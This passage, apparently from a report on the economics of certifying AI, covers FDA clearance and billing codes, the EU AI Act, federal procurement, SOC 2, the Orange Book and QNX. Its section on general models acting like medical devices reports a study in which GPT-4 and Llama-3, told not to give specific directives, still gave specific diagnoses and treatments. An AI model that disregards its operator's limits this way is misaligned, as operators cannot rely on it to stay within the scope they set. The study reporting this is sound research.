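A sales rule stops brokers from choosing the general model, so their share of the loss no longer matters. The rule therefore works on buyers who would otherwise pay nothing extra for safety. But it also denies the general model to brokers for whom it was the better choice, and a lax certificate raises the price as much as a strict one. The $6.00 is a ceiling, since two certified sellers can undercut each other until the price falls to their costs.

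A purchaser's rule has the same effect on a smaller market, where sales may not cover the cost of the certificate. If a government department accounts for 400,000 declarations a year and a $5 million certificate lasts two years, the seller needs $6.25 per declaration to recover that cost, which is more than anyone would pay. With 2 million declarations a year, the seller would need only $1.25.

### What FDA clearance requires

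The United States has rules for both selling medical software and paying for it. A company generally needs FDA authorisation to sell software for diagnosing or treating disease, unless the law exempts that software or the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirement.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. About 97% went through 510(k) clearance, the lighter kind of review. The researchers found details of a study for only 53% of the devices, and just six devices had a randomised trial. Where they could find a sample size, the median was 300. A device that made no serious errors in 300 cases could still make them in up to about 1 in 100 cases.

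The total has since risen to 1,357, but only three of those devices were tested for whether they improve patients' outcomes, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. An accuracy test can still be good evidence of how well a device does a narrow job. IDx-DR, which had a 900-patient trial, has much better evidence than most cleared devices. But the sales rule protects all cleared devices equally from uncleared competitors, so a manufacturer has little reason to collect more evidence than the FDA requires, apart from the legal protection that full approval brings.

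### Billing code 92229

Clearance lets a company sell its product, but a clinic also wants to know who will pay for using it. American doctors bill insurers using numbered codes, maintained by the American Medical Association (AMA), that each describe one service. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, was the first AI product to get a code. When a clinic photographs a diabetic patient's retinas and software reports whether there are signs of disease, without an eye doctor reading the pictures, the clinic can bill under code 92229. It then pays the software company out of what it receives.

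Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, calculates most doctors' fees from three components: the doctor's work, the practice's expenses and the cost of malpractice insurance. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* (Dogra, Silva and Rajpurkar, 2024) explains that the work component of billing code 92229 is zero because the software reads the images by itself. The payment therefore depends mostly on practice expenses, a category designed for costs such as nurses' time and equipment. Medicare's administrators have acknowledged that their method is poorly suited to AI software.

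Medicare has paid roughly $45 per examination. If the photographs cost a clinic $15 in staff time and equipment, it can pay up to $30 for the software's reading without losing money. A free reading from a general model would leave the clinic $15 out of pocket, because the clinic couldn't bill Medicare for it. This gives the certified product a large advantage, but Medicare pays the same whether the software detects 87% of cases or 95%.

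Few products have such a billing code. A permanent (Category I) code requires FDA authorisation, strong evidence and widespread use. Dogra and colleagues found that machine-learning software had only two at the end of 2024, 92229 and 75580. The second covers software that estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a scan. Newer technologies can get a temporary Category III code, which lets insurers track their use but doesn't guarantee payment. Software that helps a doctor read a scan often earns nothing extra, because insurers treat its help as part of the reading they already pay for. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (Changaris and Niameh, 2026) adds that outputs such as warnings about a patient's risk generally match no billing code.

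Medicare sometimes pays hospitals extra for using new technology, for up to three years. Viz.ai won the first of these payments for AI, with software that alerts doctors to a type of stroke. Medicare rejected applications for other AI products because they didn't improve enough on existing technology. This test comes closer to rewarding quality than a billing code does, because the applicant has to show an advantage over what hospitals already use.

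Billing codes favour narrow systems because each code describes a particular service. A general model that can read a chest scan, compare it with last year's and write the report doesn't fit any of them. Dogra and colleagues suggest new codes that cover several tasks, or additions to existing codes that show how much of the work AI did. If insurers adopt either idea, FDA-cleared general models will be able to qualify for the same kind of payment.

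### What insurers have paid for

This paid market was small until recently. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the claims of about 16 million privately insured American adults for AI software billing codes. From 2018 to 2023, insurers paid for 14,133 uses involving 8,272 patients, or about one adult in 1,900. Annual use rose from 335 to 6,939 over that period.

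Three-quarters of those uses were blood-flow analysis of heart scans. All the other coded services, including retinal screening, accounted for a total of 3,558 uses in six years. Having a code therefore doesn't ensure that doctors will use the product.

These figures leave out AI built into scanners or medical record systems and software that hospitals buy from their general budgets. They also stop in 2023 and don't include the amounts paid. An earlier claims analysis by Kevin Wu and others in *NEJM AI* found median negotiated prices of about $128 for retinal screening and $1,040 for the heart analysis. Private insurers thus paid well above Medicare's rate for the retinal test. But these prices cover the whole service, and providers can't bill for it if they use an uncleared product, so the prices don't show how much of the money was for the evidence.

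### Doctors' use of uncleared AI

Use of AI that gives advice in text has grown much faster. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users of OpenEvidence, the specialised product that answers doctors' clinical questions, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries, about half of them related to clinical decisions. Equal numbers would not be expected, because a typed question takes seconds and is free for the doctor, while a heart scan needs a patient and an expensive machine. But the difference shows how quickly doctors will adopt a convenient free product without waiting for clearance or a billing code.

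In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of doctors used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The share who used it to summarise research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39%, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. By November, more than half of doctors in another survey said they used AI daily (Vaidya, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, 2026).

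These surveys don't separate general models from specialised products. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that clinicians tend to rely on healthcare tools while patients use ChatGPT and Gemini. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the Harvard figures for OpenEvidence make the claim plausible.

OpenAI now competes for these users. Its *ChatGPT for Clinicians* is free to verified American doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, and includes medical search with citations. OpenAI states on its page that clinicians "remain responsible for all care decisions". Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* quotes the company as saying that clinicians' use of ChatGPT more than doubled in a year.

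In the AMA's survey, 88% of doctors called proof of safety and effectiveness important for adopting AI. Yet many use products that the FDA hasn't reviewed. They may consider looking up a guideline safe enough without such proof, or be satisfied with a citation they can check. In either case, they would have little reason to pay extra for assurance on everyday questions.

### When a general model behaves like a medical device

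Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its seller intends it to do. A developer can therefore keep a chatbot outside the FDA's rules by saying it isn't for diagnosis, even if the chatbot diagnoses patients when asked.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a model's answers outside those rules. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 to support a professional's judgement without giving specific directives, especially in emergencies. They described five emergencies, including a stroke and an opioid overdose, and repeated each request five times. All of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment, that the FDA's guidance would treat as the output of a medical device. Adding 48 examples from the guidance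 didn't change the overall rates.

In the experiment, a free product did work for which a company selling a purpose-built tool would have needed clearance. All of the advice was clinically appropriate, so the experiment doesn't show that the models were dangerous. The models are now obsolete, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but their developers have little commercial reason to make them less helpful in an emergency.

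A later study at the University of Pennsylvania found a different weakness, inconsistency. Researchers gave six models the same four difficult hospital cases five times each, and the models often changed their recommendations. Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, reports that OpenEvidence was the most consistent. A doctor who asks a question once would not notice this problem, but a regulator could require companies to measure it.

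### The FDA's 2026 guidance

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its rules for decision-support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 law that exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) sets out the law's four conditions. To be exempt, the software must:

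1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing;
2. display or analyse medical information;
3. support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. let the professional review the basis for each recommendation without having to rely mainly on the software.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the FDA has removed this wording. The FDA now intends not to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software could recommend a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, which a doctor would then revise and approve.

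The guidance gives examples but, as Arnold & Porter point out, doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Software for urgent decisions can also now qualify for the exemption, so some of the answers that Weissman and colleagues counted as device-like might not count today. But software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours still needs FDA review, as does software that analyses images.

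The rule therefore protects some narrow systems much better than others. Retinal screening software analyses images, so a competitor can't avoid clearance by letting a doctor check its reasoning. The billing code also protects the software. A company that sells written treatment advice has neither protection. An uncleared product can offer almost the same service if it shows its sources and leaves the decision to the doctor. If that product is free, the company has to convince buyers that its own is worth paying for, which is harder because the general models scored higher in the *Nature Medicine* comparison.

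Even for images, the protection is incomplete, because the FDA regulates what companies sell and generally leaves doctors to decide how to practise. A doctor can upload a retinal photograph to a general model for a second opinion and take responsibility for the result. The clinic can't bill for code 92229, but a practice that receives a fixed annual sum per patient doesn't need to bill for each test.

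A regulator can also change which products need clearance after a company has paid for it. In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. Six months later, new guidance described a very similar product as an acceptable wellness product. Arnold & Porter expect companies with cleared products to watch for wellness products that make similar claims. A manufacturer that paid to clear a blood pressure monitor might now face competitors that can skip that expense if they avoid medical claims and validate their readings.

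The FDA has not decided how to treat generative AI in medical devices. By July 2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none used a large language model, according to *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to assess and monitor generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering requiring some of these devices to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks.

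Such a test could help general models as well as narrow ones, because a developer could seek authorisation for one clinical task at a time. It would reward assurance only if the pass mark were demanding or the FDA published the scores. The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that hospital and doctor groups want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance. If the FDA agrees, developers will have more reason to produce evidence, though doctors may feel less need to pay extra for it.

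### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a sales rule that applies well beyond medicine, to two groups of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts and many medical devices. The second is AI for listed uses, including choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit, marking exams and assessing claims for public benefits. Software that fills in customs declarations for a broker isn't on the list.

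A provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

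For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Outside assessors mainly check certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, and products like medical devices that already needed outside assessment. A recruitment tool can therefore carry a CE mark even if nobody outside the company has tested it. Regulators can demand the documentation, but the mark doesn't help an employer choose between two tools that both carry it. The accuracy figures are more useful for that choice if both companies measured accuracy in the same way.

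The Act is stricter on general models than American device law in one respect. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. These duties make a cheap substitute much more expensive for a buyer that obeys the law. But a manager who pastes a few CVs into a chatbot may never learn of the rule, and a regulator would have difficulty detecting this use.

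The Act also exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare work for a human decision, unless they profile people. A seller can therefore try to design a product that falls just outside the rule, much as a seller of medical software can.

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are about 5% to 9% of the price. The Act also requires a quality management system, and a study for the Commission estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A small seller of one narrow system can't spread this cost over many products, as a large general-purpose software company can.

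An amendment postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready in time.

There is little evidence about how the delay affected sellers that had prepared early, and no published sales or price data for them. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause, which suggests that many large companies saw the duties as a burden. A smaller company with its documents ready might have preferred the original date, because slower rivals would then have had to leave the market or catch up.

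Suppose a seller of recruitment software spent €500,000 to be ready by August 2026. If its capital costs 10% a year, the 16-month delay costs it about €67,000. It also loses any premium it hoped to charge while rivals were still preparing. If it updates its AI model during the delay, it may have to repeat some tests, while a rival that waited can do the work once, to finished standards. Systems on sale before the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, so the delay also gives competitors more time to qualify.

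The postponement may also discourage sellers from investing early to comply with later rules. A seller that sees an even chance of another postponement has good reason to wait until the date is certain. A seller that complies early can still show its documents to cautious customers, but they are worth only what those customers would have paid for them without the law.

### Selling AI to the US government

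The US government could create a large market for assured AI through its own purchasing. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI, one on how agencies use it and one on how they buy it. Stricter requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Senior AI officials can waive these requirements in some cases.

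The memoranda require the agency to do the testing and don't require a certificate from the seller. A well-tested narrow system still has an advantage, because credible results from the seller could save the agency the cost of its own tests. Confirming that a system makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 declarations would cost about $150,000, as in the broker's case. But the memoranda don't set a maximum error rate, and an agency could satisfy them with a much smaller test.

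In December 2025 the budget office added rules requiring language models to be "truth-seeking" and politically neutral. Agencies must ask sellers for documents such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. Those documents describe the model in general, so an agency can learn little from them about how often the model will fail at the agency's own work.

Cloud software for federal agencies also generally needs a security authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme that lets many agencies rely on one review. The standard for moderately sensitive data has more than 300 security controls, covering such things as who can log in and how the company responds to a break-in. None of them measures whether an AI system gives the right answer. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that authorisation cost from tens of thousands to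 millions of dollars.

This fixed cost favours products with many users. If authorisation costs $1 million, the cost per user is 50 cents for a general model that two million federal employees use and $1,000 for a narrow tool with 1,000 users. FedRAMP has been developing a faster, more automated process, but in August 2025 it began giving priority to AI chat services for routine use by federal workers, which helps sellers of general models first.

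The same month, the government's purchasing agency began announcing cheap deals for general models under its OneGov programme. OpenAI offered each agency ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year, and Anthropic matched the price. Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency through 2026, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents for 18 months. On those terms, OpenAI's offer ran out in August 2026 and xAI's ends in March 2027.

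Like other price cuts for general models, the low price itself hardly changes how much more a buyer would pay for a narrow system. The larger effect is probably on the work involved in purchasing. Once an agency has a contract and its staff have accounts, they can try the general model on a new task in minutes. To buy a narrow system, the agency must find money, run a purchase and perhaps wait for FedRAMP authorization.

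The deals were also introductory offers, which companies typically make hoping to charge more later. If prices rise sharply, agencies will have a reason to compare alternatives again. But by then their staff will have built habits and saved instructions around the general model, so a narrow competitor will have to be enough of an improvement to justify changing them.

### What private customers demand

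Large companies also set their own purchasing rules. Before signing a contract, their security teams commonly use a questionnaire to ask the seller such things as whether it encrypts stored data and how quickly it reports a breach. Many companies also require a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines the seller's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

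Suppose a SOC 2 audit costs a software company $50,000 and a customer worth $100,000 a year in profit won't buy without it. The company pays for the audit even if it can't raise its price. Its competitors do the same for the same reason, and soon every serious seller has a report. Customers then have no reason to pay extra for one, although a seller without it still loses the contract.

A SOC 2 report also does little to distinguish narrow systems from general models. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 Type 2 reports for their business products, and they can spread the cost over far more customers than a specialist can. Every SOC 2 report must cover security, but sellers choose whether to include "processing integrity", which is about whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even when a seller includes it, the auditor examines the company's controls and doesn't certify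 how often an AI model picks the wrong tariff code.

A purchaser's requirement helps the seller of a verified narrow system only if the general model can't easily meet it. For example, a large importer could ask its brokers for the rate of serious errors on customs declarations, measured by an outside tester on recent cases. The maker of the narrow system would already have these results and could send them the same day, while a broker using a general model would first have to pay for the test.

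## Forty years of selling certified software

Verified AI is too new to have much sales history, but makers of ordinary software have sold products with outside certificates since the 1980s, with mixed results. American computer makers built systems for the government's highest security grades and found few buyers. But QNX, a car operating system with a safety certificate, earns high margins even though it competes with Linux, which is free.

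### The Orange Book

By 1970 the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to keep secret information on mainframe computers that people without a security clearance could also use. Most of its flights were unclassified, but it occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. No computer on the market could reliably keep secret and unclassified information apart. Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that an expert panel put the cost of lacking such computers at about $100 million a year.

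At first the Defense Department paid contractors to develop secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided to grade commercial products instead, hoping that computer makers would compete for the higher grades. It published its criteria in August 1983 in a book with an orange cover. The lowest grade, D, meant minimal protection, and each grade above it added requirements.

| Grade | Main addition | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
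|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A more carefully structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse fully | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | 4 |

Early drafts also had a grade A2, for a proof that extended to the code, as the seL4 proof later did. The final version mentioned this only as a future possibility.

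The biggest step for users was from C2 to B1. On a C2 system, a file's owner can share it with anyone. On a B1 system, a program that has read a secret file cannot write to an unclassified one, even if its user wants it to. This rule stops a malicious program from leaking secrets, but also stops an officer from copying a harmless sentence out of a secret document.

The Orange Book's drafters expected computer makers to get their existing products graded C2, add security labels to reach B1, and then build the systems the drafters really wanted, at B2 and above. The evaluators' staff called B1 "training wheels". The drafters assumed that government buyers would demand the higher grades and that private companies would want labels too.

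By 1990 the evaluators had completed 20 evaluations, only three of them at B2 or above. Lipner blames limited demand. IBM, for example, built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system in the mid-1980s, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

Evaluation was also harder than sellers had expected, even at the lower grades. An early draft of the Orange Book had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product. In 1984 RACF received only C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought doing so would slow the computer too much, but a competing product did it and got C2.

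Sellers also complained that evaluators kept widening the requirements. In an online forum in 1988, one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". By then evaluators were demanding detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the book required little documentation at those grades. Some companies hired contractors to write documents that their developers never used.

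### Digital's cancelled system

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest American computer makers, spent most of the 1980s developing a system intended for grade A1. It would let one of the company's VAX computers run several copies of Digital's ordinary operating systems, each at a different level of secrecy. Customers were testing it when Digital cancelled it in 1990.

Lipner attributes the cancellation to "an insufficient market". He had managed Digital's work on secure systems, so he was well placed to know about likely sales. But he was also explaining a decision made by his own side of the company, and he relies partly on his own earlier paper. Engineers who worked on the system remembered many interested customers.

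Both accounts could be correct, because interested customers may place few orders. If finishing and supporting the system had cost $5 million a year and each machine had brought in an extra $50,000, Digital would have needed to sell 100 machines a year to break even. It would still have lost money if sixty agencies had each bought one. Foreign sales would also have been difficult, since American export rules in the early 1990s treated systems above B2 as munitions.

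No public sales forecast settles the disagreement, but the wider record supports Lipner's view. IBM had also given up on a high-grade product, and no company began a new one after 1990. An unusually bad decision at Digital would not explain why its competitors stayed out of the market.

### "C2 by '92"

A 1987 government policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. The evaluators promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy created demand for certificates, but more slowly than the slogan implied. Evaluators completed 30 evaluations by the end of 1992 and another 46 by the end of 1998, 17 of them in 1994.

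Of the 76 evaluations, 61 were at B1 or below. Buyers had fewer than 76 products to choose from, because some were evaluated several times in successive versions. The few later evaluations at B2 and above included new versions of systems already on the market.

The rule raised the number of certified products but gave buyers little reason to pay extra for one. Most large computer makers got C2 for their standard operating systems, and agencies could hardly buy a commercial system without it. As with SOC 2 audits today, sellers needed the certificate to compete but couldn't easily charge more for it. An agency that wanted to comply also had no reason to pay for B2, because C2 was enough.

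A certificate could cover much less than buyers might assume. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 security rating in 1995, but only for computers without a network connection. Windows NT 4.0 received the rating with networking included in late 1999, more than three years after its release and a few months before Windows 2000 replaced it.

The certificates were also poor evidence of security. In the late 1990s independent researchers began finding and publishing flaws in commercial software, and according to Lipner evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". By then Common Criteria was replacing the Orange Book, and its members eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit. In 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluations of operating systems improved security too little to justify their cost.

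This is likely because the lower grades mainly required features, such as logins and activity records. An attacker who finds a programming error can often bypass those features, and evaluators could confirm that a login worked without finding such an error.

This finding applies much less to A1. So few high-grade systems were in use that attackers rarely had a reason to attack them, and the seL4 kernel later resisted hired attackers well. Buyers may therefore have been right to doubt the common certificates but wrong to turn down the rare ones. Most could not tell which certificates to trust, because the same programme issued them all.

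### QNX and its margins

QNX dates from the early 1980s, and BlackBerry, the former smartphone maker, has owned it since 2010. Like seL4, it is a microkernel, so components such as device drivers run as separate programs outside the core. If the program that handles a car's camera crashes, the one that shows the driver's speed can keep running. The safety version of QNX has a certificate from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, but QNX has no machine-checked proof like seL4's.

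Carmakers pay QNX a royalty for each vehicle. BlackBerry (2026) reported in April that more than 275 million vehicles contained its software and that its royalty backlog was about $950 million. The backlog is an estimate of future royalties from vehicle programmes that have already chosen QNX.

| Period | QNX revenue | Gross margin | Adjusted EBITDA margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to February 2026 | $268.0 million | 83% | 26% |
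| December 2025 to February 2026 | $78.7 million | 84% | 27% |
| March to May 2026 | $72.3 million | 86% | 27% |
| June to August 2026 | $80.3 million | 87% | about 36% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying the product. Adjusted EBITDA is profit after those costs and the costs of research, sales and administration, but before interest, tax and some other costs. The figures for the latest quarter come from EconoTimes' *BlackBerry Reports Record QNX Revenue as Automotive Software Grows* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *BlackBerry (BB) Q2 2027* (2026). Revenue in that quarter was 27% higher than a year earlier and exceeded $75 million, the top of BlackBerry's forecast range.

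A gross margin of 87% is weak evidence of a premium, because any successful software company can have a high gross margin when another copy costs almost nothing to make. Gross margin also leaves out research spending, which includes most of the work of developing software to a safety standard. In the quarter to May, BlackBerry spent $18.9 million on research for QNX, about 26% of the division's revenue. The adjusted EBITDA margin is therefore a better guide to whether certified software pays, and at 26% to 36% it suggests a healthy business.

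Even that profit doesn't measure the assurance premium, because carmakers are also paying for fast and predictable response times, development tools and years of support. Linux has no licence fee, but a carmaker that uses it has to pay engineers to adapt it and fix its security flaws for as long as the cars are on the road, so the difference in total cost may be much smaller than the royalty.

### Why carmakers pay

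Carmakers manage the risk of electronic failures under the international standard ISO 26262. Engineers give three scores to each way a function could fail. Severity, from 1 to 3, describes how badly people could be hurt. Exposure, from 1 to 4, describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from 1 to 3, describes how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm.

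The scores determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The standard sets this out in a table, which works like adding the three numbers:

| Total | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | No special safety requirements |

A fault that jerks the steering wheel at motorway speed could kill people, motorway driving is common, and few drivers could react in time. The fault scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, so the steering software has to meet ASIL D. If almost every driver could easily correct the fault, the controllability score would fall to 1 and the required level to ASIL B. A fault that only silences the radio usually has no safety level.

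Higher levels call for stricter design, testing and independent review. The standard also sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, such as a failed chip. At ASIL D, the target is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The standard has no such target for software errors, so a certificate for QNX is evidence of careful development but doesn't give a buyer the failure rate that the customs broker needed.

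ISO 26262 isn't a law, but carmakers write it into contracts with their suppliers, and a carmaker that ignored it would struggle to defend itself in court after an accident. A carmaker can use an uncertified operating system if it produces the missing evidence itself. Producing that evidence is expensive, as it is for aircraft software, and TÜV Rheinland's certificate lets many carmakers share the cost of doing so once.

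Carmakers also pay for many of their own failures. If a carmaker sells 500,000 cars of one model and pays a $10 royalty on each for a certified system, the royalties come to $5 million. A recall at $150 per car would cost $75 million. The system therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a recall by more than about 6.7 percentage points, even without counting lawsuits or lost sales. This benefit will shrink if carmakers can fix more faults over the internet without calling cars in.

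QNX has done worse where safety matters less. It was once a leading system for infotainment, which covers a car's music, maps and apps. Ford chose it in 2014, then announced in 2021 that it would move to Google's Android, which is built on Linux. Drivers wanted familiar apps, and an infotainment failure rarely hurts anyone.

Many cars now use both certified and general-purpose software. QNX sells a hypervisor, software that lets several operating systems share one computer without interfering with each other. Android can run the maps while QNX keeps the warning lights working on the same chip. The carmaker gets the apps from a general product and buys assurance only for the functions that need it.

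### A certified Linux

Linux was hard to certify because thousands of people had written its tens of millions of lines of code without following a car safety standard. But in 2025 the assessor exida certified Red Hat's In-Vehicle Operating System, a version of Linux for cars, to ASIL B. ASIL B is two levels below QNX's certification but high enough for many instrument panels and reversing cameras.

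The certificate could also help Linux compete for more critical work. ISO 26262 lets a carmaker meet an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B parts if they are independent enough that one fault can't disable both. But the carmaker has to prove that independence and pay for two parts, so a single ASIL D system will often still be simpler.

QNX's results since then show no sign of price pressure. Its gross margin has risen, and BlackBerry announced on 20 October 2026 that the royalty backlog had passed $1.2 billion, up 26% since the end of February. *BlackBerry Jumps 6% as Record QNX Backlog Extends Rally* (Moadel, 2026) reports that management attributed the growth to its newest operating system, a first order for a larger product called Alloy Kore, and sales for robots, factories and medical devices.

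It is too early to conclude that Red Hat has had no effect. Carmakers choose an operating system years before a vehicle goes on sale, so today's royalties mostly reflect decisions from before 2025. Moadel notes that the backlog becomes revenue only when vehicles enter production. Lower prices on new contracts would take several years to reduce the margin.

The growing backlog is better evidence about recent decisions, but it reflects both price and the amount of software sold. Alloy Kore adds other companies' software to QNX, and BlackBerry told investors in 2025 that it expected the combined product to bring "a significant uplift" in royalties per vehicle. The first Alloy Kore order, from a joint venture of Daimler Truck and Volvo Group, accounted for more than $100 million of the backlog's increase of about $250 million. BlackBerry could therefore have cut its price for the operating system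 alone and still reported a record backlog.

Competition may also take forms other than price. BlackBerry has issued more than 12,000 free QNX licences to increase awareness and adoption, probably in part because so many young programmers already know Linux. Morningstar's *BlackBerry Earnings*, from the summer, forecast that QNX would grow by at least 10% a year over the long term but gave the company no "economic moat", Morningstar's term for an advantage that protects profits from competitors for many years. That rating covers all of BlackBerry, including its secure messaging business, so it is only weak evidence about QNX.

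### Why the two cases ended differently

| Factor | High-grade secure computers | QNX |
|---|---|---|
| Binding standard | Agencies had to buy only C2 | Each function in a car has a required level, up to ASIL D |
| Who bears the cost of failure | Mostly people outside the office that bought the computer | Largely the carmaker |
| Price compared with the whole product | Security affected the choice of the whole computer | A small part of the price of a car |
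| Speed of change | New versions overtook evaluations | A car model stays in production for years |
| Lost features | Users could not share information freely | Drivers notice no difference |

The car standard ties the required level of assurance to the danger, so a carmaker can't use an ASIL B system by itself for steering that needs ASIL D. But the government's rule set the same minimum for a wide range of agencies, so an office with highly sensitive secrets could comply with the same C2 system as an office with ordinary ones.

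The two kinds of buyer also bore different shares of the loss when a product failed. A leaked military plan might lead to deaths, but the office that bought the computer would bear little of that loss, whereas a carmaker pays for a recall out of its own profits.

QNX is cheap compared with the product it goes into. If only 10 million new cars a year contained it and accounted for all of its $268 million in revenue, carmakers would pay about $27 per car, less than 0.1% of the price of a $30,000 car. A buyer of a high-grade computer, by contrast, was choosing the machine its staff would use every day, so anything the machine did badly counted against buying it.

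High-grade computers did some things very badly. In the Military Message Experiment, researchers tried the Orange Book's approach to secrecy in an email system and found it almost unusable. The strict rules kept people from doing ordinary work, and the exceptions that let them do it weakened the mathematical guarantee. Businesses had even less use for secrecy labels. QNX places no comparable restriction on a car's driver, because it runs out of sight and does a fixed job.

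We can't tell from two cases that differ in all five respects which difference mattered. The binding standard might explain the whole outcome, or it might not have been enough without the low price. QNX's history in infotainment narrows this down slightly. It lost ground there even though it was selling to the same carmakers and the operating system was still a small part of the car's price. The main differences were that no safety standard protected it and that customers missed the apps.

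The choice of cases may also make both outcomes look more typical than they are. QNX is easy to study because it survived and its owner publishes accounts. A company that paid for a certificate and closed two years later leaves few records. The Orange Book is famous partly because it failed, though one of its first high-grade systems still had a successor on sale in 2014. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of all the companies that tried selling certified software, including those that failed, which would be needed to estimate how often it pays.

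### What carries over to AI

QNX now sells certified software to run underneath AI. In June 2026 BlackBerry reported that it was combining its safety operating system with Nvidia's computers for robots and medical equipment. An AI model might decide where a robot's arm should go, while a separate certified program stops the arm if someone steps too close. The customer pays for assurance that the stop will work, while the model's decisions remain unproven.

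Medicine shares some of the conditions that helped QNX. Software that reads retinal photographs needs clearance in the United States, and a clinic that wants only a screening result loses little by buying a product that does nothing else. Clinics and manufacturers can also be sued over a missed disease. But the software can be a large part of the price, taking up to two-thirds of what Medicare pays for a retinal examination, so a clinic has good reason to look for something cheaper. The market for written medical advice is closer to the one for infotainment, because general models can often provide advice without clearance and doctors value being able to ask about anything.

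In finance, the conditions depend on the job. A lender that uses AI to assess loan applications bears the loss when borrowers don't repay. If it pays $2 more per application for a better-tested system and approves half of the applicants, the extra cost is $4 per loan. That is tiny on a $20,000 loan, and preventing one $10,000 loss in every 2,500 loans would cover it. The lender also loses little by using a system that only assesses credit. But when the system wrongly rejects someone, some of the harm falls on the applicant, so the lender may pay to reduce missed defaults but not to make refusals fairer.

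Banks also have experience checking such systems themselves. In 2011 American bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to have their models validated by people who had not developed them. Like the car standard, this guidance makes evidence a normal part of the purchase, but a large bank with its own validation team may value a seller's certificate less. Fraud detection models are harder to keep certified, because criminals change their methods and the bank has to keep updating the model.

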